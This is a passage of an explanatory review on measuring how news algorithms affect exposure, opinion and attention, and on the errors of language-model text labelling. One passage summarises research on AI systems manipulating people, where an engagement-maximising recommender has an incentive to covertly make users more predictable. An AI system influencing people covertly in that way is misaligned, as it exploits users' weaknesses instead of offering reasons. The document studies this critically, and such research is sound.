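# Measuring how news algorithms affect exposure, opinion and attention

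## News algorithms and what studies of their effects measure

A news algorithm is software that selects, orders or summarises news for a user. Social media feeds, search engines, video sites and news apps all use them. For more than a decade, researchers have asked whether these algorithms narrow the range of news people see, change their political opinions, or move public attention from one issue to another. They still disagree, partly because they use the same terms for different measurements.

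### From publication to public discussion

In a hypothetical example, a regional newspaper reports that the local hospital will close its maternity ward, and an editor posts the article on the paper's website and Facebook page. The story is now available. Availability is the easiest stage to measure because researchers can download articles and public posts in bulk.

A reader who opens Facebook sees only some of what is available, in an order that the news algorithm sets. Usually the software orders posts by predicted engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University gives the commercial reason: long sessions, frequent reactions and return visits stand for attention that companies can sell to advertisers. When Twitter, now X, published its ranking code in March 2023, the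 computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, described it as a standard algorithm of this kind. In the full essay on the Knight Institute's site Narayanan explains the formula. Statistical models estimate the probability *p* of each reaction by this user to this post, and the software multiplies each probability by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

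score = *w*(like) × *p*(like) + *w*(reply) × *p*(reply) + …

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 20. If our reader has a 10% chance of liking the maternity story and a 1% chance of replying, the story scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. A football result with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.24, so it ranks lower. If the reply weight were 5, the football result would rank higher, with 0.21 to the maternity story's 0.15. X's newer code, released in January 2026, still ranks posts by predicted engagement. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a model adapted from the language model Grok-1 now ranks posts from followed accounts alongside those from the rest of the platform.

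Even a ranking algorithm's complete code does not show how many people saw a story. Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warns that this does not mean two to four times the audience. Reactions to posts affect later rankings, so the gain in audience could be smaller or larger, and only the company could have measured it.

Exposure is what appears on a reader's screen. Platforms' internal logs record it best. Researchers without access to these logs recruit volunteers to install a browser extension or tracking app, or ask people what they remember seeing. *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a literature review from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, points out that tracking software captures little of what happens inside apps such as Facebook and nothing offline, and that many people recall their own news use badly.

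Engagement comes next, and many studies rely on it because so much of it is public. It is a poor measure of exposure, since most people who see a post leave no trace. It is also a poor measure of agreement. Dahlgren (2021), in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure*, gives the example of an atheist who visits a religious website to look for counterarguments. Our reader might click on the maternity story out of anger, or "like" it mainly for friends to see.

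Logs don't show whether the reader now thinks the hospital closure is wrong, so researchers must ask, preferably before and after. They can measure public discussion, the last step, by counting how much of a week's news and posting concerns the hospital. A change at one step need not cause a change at the next. For example, a new ranking can alter exposure a great deal without changing opinion.

### What each discipline supplies

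Linguists and computer scientists turn text into variables such as an article's topic, its political slant, or its frame (the selection and emphasis that suggest, say, who is to blame). Researchers now use language models for much of this work, so the models' errors can affect the results. In *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media*, Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 91 million posts from the social network Bluesky into five topics. To create gold-standard labels for comparison, they coded 239 posts by hand without seeing the model's answers. The model's estimated accuracy across all posts was 97.1%, but only 86.8% of the posts it assigned to the study's subject, the new war between Iran and the US and Israel, belonged to that topic.

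Social scientists study news algorithms with surveys and experiments. A survey can measure beliefs, but on its own it provides little evidence about algorithms. In *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026) had 451 Romanian Facebook users rate statements such as whether opinions in their feed reinforced their existing beliefs. The researchers did not inspect the feeds, so a high score could come from a narrow feed or from a respondent who had read that feeds are narrow. Also, 6,625 people had opened the questionnaire, so those who finished it may be unusual. The researchers accept that their design cannot establish causes, which makes their suggestion that algorithms create an illusion of diversity a hypothesis.

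Network scientists describe who is connected to whom by treating accounts as points and follows, replies or reposts as ties. They then look for homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect. Their findings depend heavily on which tie they pick. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 studies, including one of Catalan parliamentarians on Twitter, whose network of relations split into separate camps while their retweet network did not. A tie shows only that a post could have reached someone.

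Combining these methods takes a lot of work. *Tracking the Filter bubble*, by van Atteveldt, Hollink and colleagues in Amsterdam, describes a plan to record what people read with a phone app and use language software to measure the diversity of issues and viewpoints in it. They planned to merge the data to separate the recommender's contribution to any narrowing from that of readers' own choices.

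### Five claims, defined so that they can fail

The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book of that name. *Cause for Concern*, an extract printed by Outlook Business, describes prediction engines that create "a unique universe of information for each of us". Pariser argued that this was new because each person is alone in the bubble, cannot see how it filters, and never chose to enter it. He also told The Marginalian, in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), that what people click on differs from what they need to know.

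As Bruns (2019) recounts in *Filter bubble*, Pariser's book opens with two similar friends who searched for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill; one got investment information and the other got news. This is thin evidence, because two searches cannot show what caused the difference. Bruns complains that Pariser never defined the term clearly, and cites three studies from 2018 that found large overlaps between different users' search results. Yet Bruns's own minimal definition, a group whose members prefer to communicate with one another, leaves out the algorithm. A more useful definition of a filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees that algorithmic personalisation causes. A test for one would give the same person a personalised and an unpersonalised ranking of the same available stories, and compare the variety of sources or viewpoints in each. If the personalised feed is just as varied,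 there is no bubble. Dahlgren distinguishes the well-supported, almost trivial claim that different clicks lead to different recommendations from the much larger and speculative claim that this polarises a whole society.

An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly meet views like their own, whatever the cause. The Reuters Institute uses an older, stricter definition by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella: a closed media space that magnifies messages and insulates them from rebuttal. Someone in a fiercely partisan Twitter circle who also watches the BBC is not insulated, so data from a single platform cannot show that a person is in an echo chamber in this sense. Researchers who surveyed people's wider news use estimated that about 2% of people in the UK were in a left-leaning echo chamber and about 5% in a right-leaning one, while more than 10% of Americans relied only on partisan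 sources.

Hartmann and colleagues counted 76 studies that support the echo chamber hypothesis, 27 with mixed results and 26 with little or no support. Studies of homophily in platform data tended to find echo chambers, while studies of exposure and of the wider media diet tended not to. These findings are largely compatible, because people can repost only their allies and still read their opponents.

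Selective exposure is readers' own tendency to choose information that supports what they already believe. Researchers can test for it by offering people supporting and challenging articles side by side and checking whether they pick the supporting ones more often. They usually find a moderate effect. Dahlgren cites a meta-analysis in which the effect averaged 0.36 standard deviations overall and 0.46 for political information (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between people). The evidence that people actively avoid challenging material is much weaker. In one study, visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo! News to read the New York Times site in the same month.

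Opinion manipulation requires more than a change of opinion, since a good article changes opinions too. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Its covertness distinguishes it from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes options. Under this definition, an experiment showing that a ranking changed opinions is not enough to establish manipulation without evidence that the influence was also hidden and intentional.

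Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) separate four questions in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over many sessions can have an incentive to make users more predictable, even though no engineer wanted that. Intent is difficult to define for software. Carroll and colleagues ask whether one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour serves an objective, but they concede that nobody agrees on how to measure this. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether an algorithm influenced them makes them more likely to say yes. Researchers need a baseline to judge harm, and the person's earlier self is a bad one, because a reader who has learned about the ward closure has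 changed, probably for the better. Susser and colleagues consider a loss of autonomy the deeper harm, but Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that such a loss needs empirical testing like any other effect.

An attention shift, finally, concerns what people think about, whichever side they take. It is a change in how attention divides among topics, and it is absent if the shares stay put. *Analyzing User Ideologies and Shared News During the 2019 Argentinian Elections* (2023) contains a simple way to calculate the shares. Give each article *i* a weight *h* for how far it concerns topic *j*. The media's agenda is the plain average of those weights over all *n* articles, and a group's agenda is the average after counting each article as often as the group shared it (*s*):

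media agenda = (1/*n*) Σ *h*(*i*,*j*)

group agenda = Σ *s*(*i*) *h*(*i*,*j*) / Σ *s*(*i*)

If three articles have health weights of 1, 0 and 0.5, health makes up half the media agenda. If a group shares the first article once, the second eight times and the third once, health makes up 1.5/10, or 15%, of that group's agenda.

A topic's share of posts and its volume can move in opposite directions. If health posts rise from 20 in 100 to 30 in 200, their volume grows by half but their share falls from 20% to 15%. A rising total also doesn't show which users account for the increase. Kalashi and colleagues followed the same Bluesky users before and after war broke out on 28 February 2026. Nearly half of those who had mostly reposted about Russia and Ukraine switched to mostly reposting about Iran, while those who had focused on Israel and Palestine more often kept reposting about that conflict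 as well as Iran. Many others had barely reposted about any conflict before. Reposts measure engagement, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate an algorithm's effect from the war's.

### Which comparison, and how to estimate it

An algorithm's effect is a difference between two situations. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand. An estimand specifies which effect is being estimated, what causes it, whom it affects, and what the comparison is.

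One estimand is the effect of using an algorithmic feed instead of a chronological one. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, so switching to it changes the order and also removes posts the algorithm had added from other accounts. Researchers estimated this effect on Facebook during the 2020 US election and on X in 2023. Another estimand is the effect of a slight change to the ranking, as when engineers cut the reply weight from 20 to 5. If a platform found that such a change had no effect on opinion, that would tell us very little about the effect of having an algorithm at all. The chronological feed reflects whom the user chose to follow and how often those accounts post, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

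An invented experiment shows how the estimation works. Four hundred Facebook users agree to take part, and a computer randomly assigns 200 to keep the algorithmic feed and 200 to get a chronological one for four weeks. Because the assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance at the start, whether in age, politics or traits nobody thought to measure. At the end, everyone rates the closure of the maternity ward from 0 (terrible) to 100 (excellent). The algorithm group averages 50 and the chronological group 47.

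Now suppose that 50 people in the chronological group disliked the feed and switched back on the first day. Dropping them could make the groups no longer comparable, because they may be the keenest news readers. The intention-to-treat effect compares everybody by the group the computer assigned them to, and here it is 3 points. If their brief time on the chronological feed had no effect on those 50, the whole difference came from the other 150, and the average effect on them was 3/0.75 = 4 points.

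To compare effects measured on different scales, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of its outcome. If the effect is 3 points and the SD is 20 points, the standardized effect is 3/20 = 0.15 SD.

Chance alone could produce a gap of 3 points. With 200 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error, the typical size of such chance gaps, is 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.9 to 6.9 points. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. Because this interval includes both zero and effects as large as a third of a standard deviation, the experiment has shown neither an effect nor the absence of one. Narrowing the interval to one point either side would take about 3,100 people per group.

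The researchers might also have asked about 19 other topics. If the feed affected none of the 20, and the answers were unrelated, there would still be a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one 95% interval excluded zero, and the researchers could write their paper about that one. Pre-registration guards against this. Before collecting data, the team files a public, dated plan that names the main outcome and the analysis, and readers can check the published paper against it.

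## Coding news text: frames in US mpox coverage and the errors of automated labels

In the invented experiment on the maternity ward, readers rated the closure themselves, but news text comes without ratings. To learn whether an algorithmic feed shows more stories that blame the government, or more hostile posts, a person or a program has to read and label each item. Any labelling mistakes carry over into the comparison between feeds.

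### The four elements of a frame

Most frame analysis starts from the communication scholar Robert Entman's 1993 definition. To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. Two articles about the closure of a maternity ward could frame it differently even if every fact in both were true. One might present the closure as a danger to mothers, trace it to budget cuts, describe it as a betrayal and call for the ministry to restore the money. The other might present it as a staffing problem, trace it to a shortage of midwives, describe the managers as prudent and recommend a bigger unit in the next town.

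In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) applied this definition to US coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic, which mixed medicine with arguments about sexuality, race and trust in government. They looked for emphasis frames, which differ in the considerations they raise, as when one anti-smoking message warns about the smoker's own health and another about the family's. Equivalency frames present the same information in different words, such as saying that quitting lengthens your life or that continuing to smoke shortens it. Some scholars would limit framing research to equivalency frames. This makes experiments cleaner because any difference in readers' reactions must come from the wording, whereas two emphasis frames also give readers different information. But strictly equivalent statements cover only part of what journalists do, so Kunjar and colleagues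 studied emphasis frames.

They also chose frames specific to mpox over generic ones, such as whether a story covers a single episode or a wider theme. The specific frames capture more of the argument, but unlike generic frames, they can't be used to compare coverage of different issues, such as mpox and a hospital closure.

### From 7,721 articles to seven frames

The team searched Media Cloud, an open database of online news, for articles from May to October 2022 that contained "mpox" or "monkeypox", and found 7,721. They dropped very short pieces, near-duplicates and any article that mentioned the Associated Press or Reuters, which left 3,314 articles from 131 outlets. These filters suit a study of how varied the coverage was, but would not suit a study of exposure, because they remove the agency stories that many people see because many outlets print them.

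Two of the researchers labelled a random 500 of the 3,314 articles as relevant or irrelevant, to weed out pieces that mentioned mpox only in passing, and a language model used those labels to classify the rest. That left 2,224 relevant articles. To find the frames, the same two researchers separately read 100 of these closely and compared notes. They then went through the articles again and described each frame using Entman's elements. The resulting codebook has seven frames. Both coders labelled 100 articles for all seven, and the first author labelled 400 more to train the software.

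Much of the codebook consists of rules for doubtful cases. A frame usually counts as present only if at least two of its elements appear explicitly. A report of public health measures counts as "public health failure" only if the article also criticises them. One article can contain several frames.

Articles with opposing views can share a frame in this codebook. "Epidemic preparedness and surveillance" covers both experts who wanted an emergency declaration weeks earlier and a writer who warned that Democrats might use monkeypox as a reason for lockdowns. If a news algorithm replaced every article of the first kind with one of the second, the count for this frame would not change. A study of whether an algorithm favours one side would need a separate code for stance.

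### Measuring agreement between coders

Coding is reliable if another coder, or the same coder later, would assign the same labels. It is valid if the labels capture the intended concept. Reliability is easier to check, but it does not guarantee validity, since two coders can misread a text in the same way.

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of labels on which two coders agree, which can mislead badly when a category is rare. In the 100 jointly coded mpox articles, the average frame appeared in 20%. A lazy coder who answered "absent" every time would therefore agree with the correct labels 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

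κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the lazy coder, the expected agreement is also 80%, so κ is zero. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. Kunjar and colleagues follow the common convention of treating a κ above 0.6 as reasonably reliable.

They also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low. Precision is the share of a coder's "present" labels that are correct. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of truly present cases that the coder finds. (The paper mistakenly describes recall as the share of "absent" labels that are correct.)

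### People, word counts and language models compared

Kunjar and colleagues tested three generations of software against the first author's final labels. Naive Bayes, a "bag-of-words" method, uses the words in an article but ignores their order, so it can hardly distinguish "we are supportive" from "we are not supportive". BERT and DeBERTa are smaller transformer models that process words in context but need labelled examples to learn each task. The generative models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each generative model received the codebook as an instruction and answered yes or no for each frame.

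| Coder | Relevance, κ | Frames, κ | Frames, F1 | Frames, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, before discussion | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 86% |
| Two people, after discussion | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 95% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 83% |
| BERT | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 85% |
| DeBERTa | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1, instructions only | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 81% |
| Llama 3.1, further trained | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 82% |
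| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 87% |

Relevance was easy to label because an article that repeats the word "monkeypox" is probably about monkeypox. Naive Bayes, a decades-old method, beat every generative model on this task. Frames were much harder. GPT-OSS agreed with the first author on 80% of frame labels, the same rate a coder would reach by always choosing the most common label. However, its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52, so its labels were better than chance.

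The paper's conclusion that manual coding beat all the software is based on scores taken after the two coders had discussed their disagreements and recoded the disputed articles. That is bound to raise agreement, so the comparison is uneven. Before the discussion, the coders' agreement with each other was 0.57, while Claude's agreement with the first author's final labels was 0.63. So Claude did about as well as a trained colleague who had read the codebook but not yet discussed it with the other coder. Training Llama on a researcher's comments on 30 articles, to give it something like that discussion, did not help much. Nor did breaking the codebook into 55 yes-or-no questions.

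The averages also hide large differences between frames:

| Frame | Share of articles | Two people, before discussion, κ | DeBERTa, κ | Claude, κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual stigma and transmission routes | 38% | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Racial disparities and stigmatizing name | 12% | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Global relations | 10% | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Public health failure | 19% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
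| Epidemic preparedness and surveillance | 31% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Human-interest stories | 9% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Broader health issues | 21% | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

DeBERTa did best on the two most common frames, for which it had the most training examples. Claude did best on the rest, and did very well on two rare ones. The frames that people at first disagreed on were also hard for Claude. With only 100 test articles, though, the scores for individual frames are uncertain. Claude's 0.95 on racial disparities reflects one disagreement in 100 articles, and a second would have lowered it to about 0.90.

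Software was less useful for identifying frames. Llama proposed 11 frames, which matched five of the seven human ones, but frames with similar names differed in content. Its "Global health cooperation" was about obstacles to healthcare access, whereas the human "Global relations" also included isolationist views. When Llama coded articles with each codebook, the two sets of labels differed.

Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a related task, sorting 12,000 political news articles into left, centre and right. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the reference label 48% of the time, against 33% for guessing, with a κ of 0.22. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly lower, and all three overused "centre". The results show that general improvement in models does not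 guarantee accurate political labels, so each new task needs its own check. They do not show that models have become worse at reading news, because ideology is a different concept from a frame, and Kennedy and colleagues could not confirm that their instructions matched those behind the reference labels.

### Framing by wording and framing by selection

Entman's definition covers two editorial choices, what to report and how to word it. Sobhy (2026), in *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, separates the two in 902,111 French headlines that 25 outlets published between 2022 and 2025. "Migrants are invading" differs from "Migrants are arriving" in wording. A site that fills most of its page with stories about crimes by migrants frames migrants by selection, even if each headline is neutral.

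Sobhy measured wording by counting four devices: loaded vocabulary, blame, threat, and questions. Sobhy measured selection by sorting headlines into ten types of story, such as crime, policy and elections, and then calculated how much each outlet's mix of devices, and its mix of story types, differed from the mix in all the headlines combined. The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero for identical mixes and rises as they become more different.

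The broadcaster TF1's news site had an unusual mix of wording devices (0.029) but a fairly ordinary choice of stories (0.011). The Sunday paper JDD showed the opposite pattern, with 0.002 for wording and 0.037 for story selection. A study of only tone or only topics would have missed what was distinctive about one of them.

These numbers describe the mix of devices, not how often an outlet uses them. JDD used at least one device in more of its headlines (41.9%) than TF1 did (38.3%). The regional paper Ouest-France counts as highly distinctive in both respects because its headlines are so bland. The study counts nearly any headline in question form, and leaving questions out removes about two-thirds of TF1's distance from the average.

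Across the 25 outlets, the two measures rise together, with a correlation of 0.74, so either one accounts for 54% of the variation in the other. Sobhy had decided in advance to treat them as measures of the same thing if the correlation reached 0.90. It fell short, but with so few outlets the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.94, which includes that threshold. The contrasting outlets are better evidence than the correlation that wording and selection can diverge.

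The distinction matters for news algorithms because a feed ranking usually changes which headlines a reader sees but not their wording. If it promotes crime stories, it changes selection, and if it promotes charged headlines, it changes the average wording on the screen, although no editor has rewritten anything. The audit covers what outlets published, so it concerns availability. It also cannot detect the earliest stage of selection, when an outlet ignores an event altogether.

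The audit's result also depends on a technical setting. Three language models labelled 10,000 headlines, a majority vote settled disagreements over the devices, and smaller models trained on the results labelled the rest. The smaller models give each device a score between 0 and 1, and a device counts as present if its score is above a chosen cut-off. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, 41.5% of headlines contained a device. With the stricter cut-offs Sobhy chose to limit false alarms, the figure was 34.6%.

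A majority vote among models cannot replace human labels. Two independent coders checked 499 headlines and confirmed only 42% of the threat labels chosen by the models' majority vote. In a second check of 350 headlines, the figure was 62%. On loaded vocabulary, the models agreed with one another (κ = 0.65) more than they agreed with people (0.47), and more than the people agreed among themselves (0.54). This suggests that the models share mistakes, which voting cannot remove.

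Between 2022 and 2025, the share of French headlines with a device rose from 31.7% to 38.1%, mostly because wording changed within story types. Sobhy argues that drift in the measuring tool cannot explain the rise, because one classifier scored all four years. But the same classifier's error rate can change from year to year. If the news of 2025 contained more words that trigger false alarms, the measured share would rise even if editors had not changed how they write.

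### How errors change a difference between groups

Suppose that 10% of the posts in people's chronological feeds are hostile, and 15% of those in algorithmic feeds. The true gap is 5 percentage points. Researchers label the posts with software whose sensitivity is 0.80, meaning that it catches 80% of hostile posts. Its specificity is 0.95, meaning that it correctly clears 95% of harmless ones. The share it reports is made up of hostile posts it caught and harmless posts it wrongly flagged:

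observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

For the chronological feeds this gives 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%. For the algorithmic feeds it gives 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 16.25%. Both figures are too high, yet the gap between them has shrunk to 3.75 points. When the error rates are the same in both groups, the rule is simple:

observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

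Here the multiplier is 0.75, so the measured effect is a quarter smaller than the true effect, even though the software labels 93.5% of the chronological posts correctly.

Error rates may well differ between groups. Chronological feeds might contain more sarcasm between friends, which software tends to miss. If sensitivity drops to 0.70 in the chronological feeds only, their observed share becomes 11.5% and the gap grows to 4.75 points, which is closer to the true difference only by chance. If sensitivity there drops to 0.60, the gap becomes 5.75 points, more than the true difference. If sensitivity instead drops to 0.70 in the algorithmic feeds only, the gap is 2.25 points.

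Unequal errors can even produce an apparent effect where none exists. If both kinds of feed contain 10% hostile posts, but the software's sensitivity is 0.70 for one and 0.80 for the other, the software will label 11.5% and 12.5% of posts as hostile. With 10,000 posts per group, the standard error of that gap is about 0.46 points, so the 1-point difference is statistically significant. Labelling more posts would shrink the standard error without removing the false difference.

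*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) provides a real case in which a model's overall share was correct even though many of its labels were wrong. In a set of 500 tweets, 43% contained hate speech according to the reference labels. Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, also labeled 43% as hate speech. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and the two errors cancelled out in the total. By the rule above, Zephyr's errors would shrink any difference in the share of hate speech between two groups of such tweets by more than half. Mistral, a second model of the same size, overestimated the share at 75%. These are small, older models, but the same error rates would have the same effect in any model.

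### Wrong conclusions on a large scale

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks, including stance, topic, ideology and frames, from 21 published datasets that already had human labels. They had 18 language models label the texts with several differently worded prompts, which produced 13 million labels.

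Across all the tasks, they listed 2,361 comparisons that a researcher might plausibly make, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each comparison with the human labels, then again with the labels from every combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, failed to show one that the human labels showed, or showed it in the opposite direction.

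The best models still reached wrong conclusions about 31% of the time. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 31.2%, just ahead of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The smallest models were wrong about half the time. The 31% figure averages the error rates for comparisons with and without a real difference, so the two groups count equally however many of the 2,361 comparisons fall in each. GPT-4o found a false difference in 26.3% of the comparisons without a real one. It missed 31.7% of the real differences and reversed another 4.3%.

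High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 of 0.93 but still gave the wrong conclusion half the time. Good agreement between human coders did not predict that a task was safe to automate. Adding worked examples to the prompt (few-shot prompting) or giving more detailed instructions made very little difference.

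Part of the 31% comes from how the study defines an error. Suppose the human labels give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the model's labels give 0.04. Baumann and colleagues count that as a false positive, though the evidence has barely changed. The false positive rate approached 70% when the human result lay close to the threshold. A new sample of human-coded texts might also have flipped many of these results. The researchers acknowledge that their reference results are also estimates, and report that the risk stayed largely stable when they allowed for this. Borderline cases don't explain all the errors, since some remained when results lay far from the threshold.

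All 18 models are old by the standards of late 2026, and their error rates should not be taken as those of current systems. Kennedy and colleagues tested newer models but did not use the labels to compare groups, so their study does not show how the newer models' errors would affect such comparisons. The method still applies to newer models. A team can label a sample by hand, run its planned comparison once with the hand labels and once with the model's labels, and see whether the result changes.

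Researchers can also abuse the flexibility of language models. By picking among the models and prompts in the study, a dishonest researcher could have produced a significant result for 94.4% of the comparisons that had no real difference. Using only the seven best models, the researcher could still have done so for 69.7%. A pre-registered plan that names the outcome but not the model and prompt does not prevent this. Baumann and colleagues therefore want researchers to register these choices too, and to report every combination they tried.

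### Correcting the labels with a hand-coded sample

If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity in each group, they can run the formula backwards:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the chronological feeds, (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 gives the correct 10%. Researchers have to estimate the error rates from gold-standard labels, with enough labels in each group to reveal any difference in error rates between groups. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends drawing a hand-coded sample that covers every subgroup the researchers plan to compare, keeping the hand-coded texts out of the prompts, and deciding beforehand how much agreement is good enough.

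Design-based supervised learning, a method by Egami and colleagues, reaches the same goal without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Its simplest form has four steps.

1. The model labels every post, with 1 for hostile and 0 for harmless.
2. The researchers draw a random sample in which every post had a known chance of selection, say 10%, and people code those posts without seeing the model's labels.
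3. Each hand-coded post gets a corrected value: the model's label, plus the human label minus the model's label, divided by the chance of selection. All other posts keep the model's label.
4. The researchers use these values in place of the original labels in their analysis, with standard errors that allow for the sampling.

When the person and the model agree, the label stays the same. If the model missed a hostile post, the post's corrected value is 0 + (1 − 0)/0.10 = 10. If the model wrongly flagged a harmless post, the value is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.10 = −9. Corrected values can fall outside the range 0 to 1 because each mistake found in the sample represents an estimated ten or so similar mistakes in the whole collection.

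In an example with 10,000 posts from the chronological feeds, the model flags 1,250 as hostile. Among the 1,000 posts that people check, it has on average missed 20 hostile posts and wrongly flagged 45 harmless ones, so it overcounts by 25. Each checked post represents ten, so the correction subtracts 250 and leaves 1,000 hostile posts, or 10%. In the algorithmic feeds, the same procedure reduces 1,625 flagged posts to 1,500, or 15%, which restores the gap of 5 percentage points. The correction also works when the model's error rates differ between the feeds. If its sensitivity is 0.70 in the chronological feeds, the model flags 1,150 posts, the checked sample contains on average 30 misses and 45 false alarms, and the estimate is again 1,000. The full method also uses the hand-coded posts to improve the model's predictions before correcting them.

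Correcting the labels makes the estimate less precise, because values such as 10 and −9 vary far more than zeros and ones. In this example, the standard error of the gap is about 0.5 points with uncorrected labels, 1.2 with corrected ones, and 1.5 if the researchers use only the 2,000 hand-coded posts. If the true gap is 2 points, the uncorrected labels shrink it to 1.5, which is still three standard errors from zero, so the study would nearly always detect it. The corrected estimate is right on average, but 2 points is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, so the study would miss the gap more often than not.

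Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off between false positives and missed or reversed effects. When they mixed human labels with uncorrected model labels, the false positive rate was 30–38%, rather than the 5% expected from a significance test. Design-based supervised learning reduced it sharply, and a related method, confidence-driven inference, reduced it to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points. The total risk of error was lowest, at about 20%, when they used 1,000 human labels and no model labels.

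That result differs from the worked example, where correction beat hand coding, because the model here was less accurate. Zephyr mislabelled 27% of the tweets in Kotte's test, and at that rate the simple correction adds more noise than the model's labels remove. Correction does better than hand coding when the model is more accurate or human coders are scarce. A team could find out which case applies with a test on a few hundred hand-coded posts.

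Neither method can improve on the human labels. In the mpox study, the gold standard was one researcher's reading after discussion, and the two coders' initial agreement was a κ of 0.57. Correction would pull a model's labels towards that researcher's view of what counts as, for example, "global relations". If another team defined that frame differently, it would get a different share of articles using it, with an equally valid confidence interval.

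## Who sees and shares the same news: Facebook audiences and Twitter networks

Researchers can also classify news by who shares it, rather than by its content. If mostly conservatives share an article, it counts as conservative. Two studies of Facebook used this method to find out how much political news liberals and conservatives both see, and whether feed ranking reduces this overlap. Researchers who study Twitter usually lack data on what people saw, so many have inferred echo chambers from who retweets whom.

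### From friends' posts to clicks on Facebook

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) followed 10.1 million active US users who stated a political affiliation in their profiles. Facebook employed and funded the researchers, so they could use its internal logs. Between July 2014 and January 2015, US users shared 7 million distinct web links. Text-classification software marked about 13% of them as hard news, such as politics and world affairs, rather than sport or entertainment. The researchers kept 226,000 hard-news links that at least 20 people with a stated affiliation had shared.

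Each link's score is the average political affiliation of the people who shared it, from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). Links to Fox News averaged +0.80 and links to the Huffington Post −0.65. The score does not measure slant, so a neutral report of bad unemployment figures under a Democratic president could score as conservative because conservatives liked the news and shared it.

Bakshy and colleagues then tracked "cross-cutting" links, which are links aligned with the other side. Friends shared hard news with these users 3.8 billion times. The link appeared on the user's screen in 903 million of those cases, and users clicked 59 million times.

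| Cross-cutting share of hard-news links | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 23% | about 34% |
| Clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

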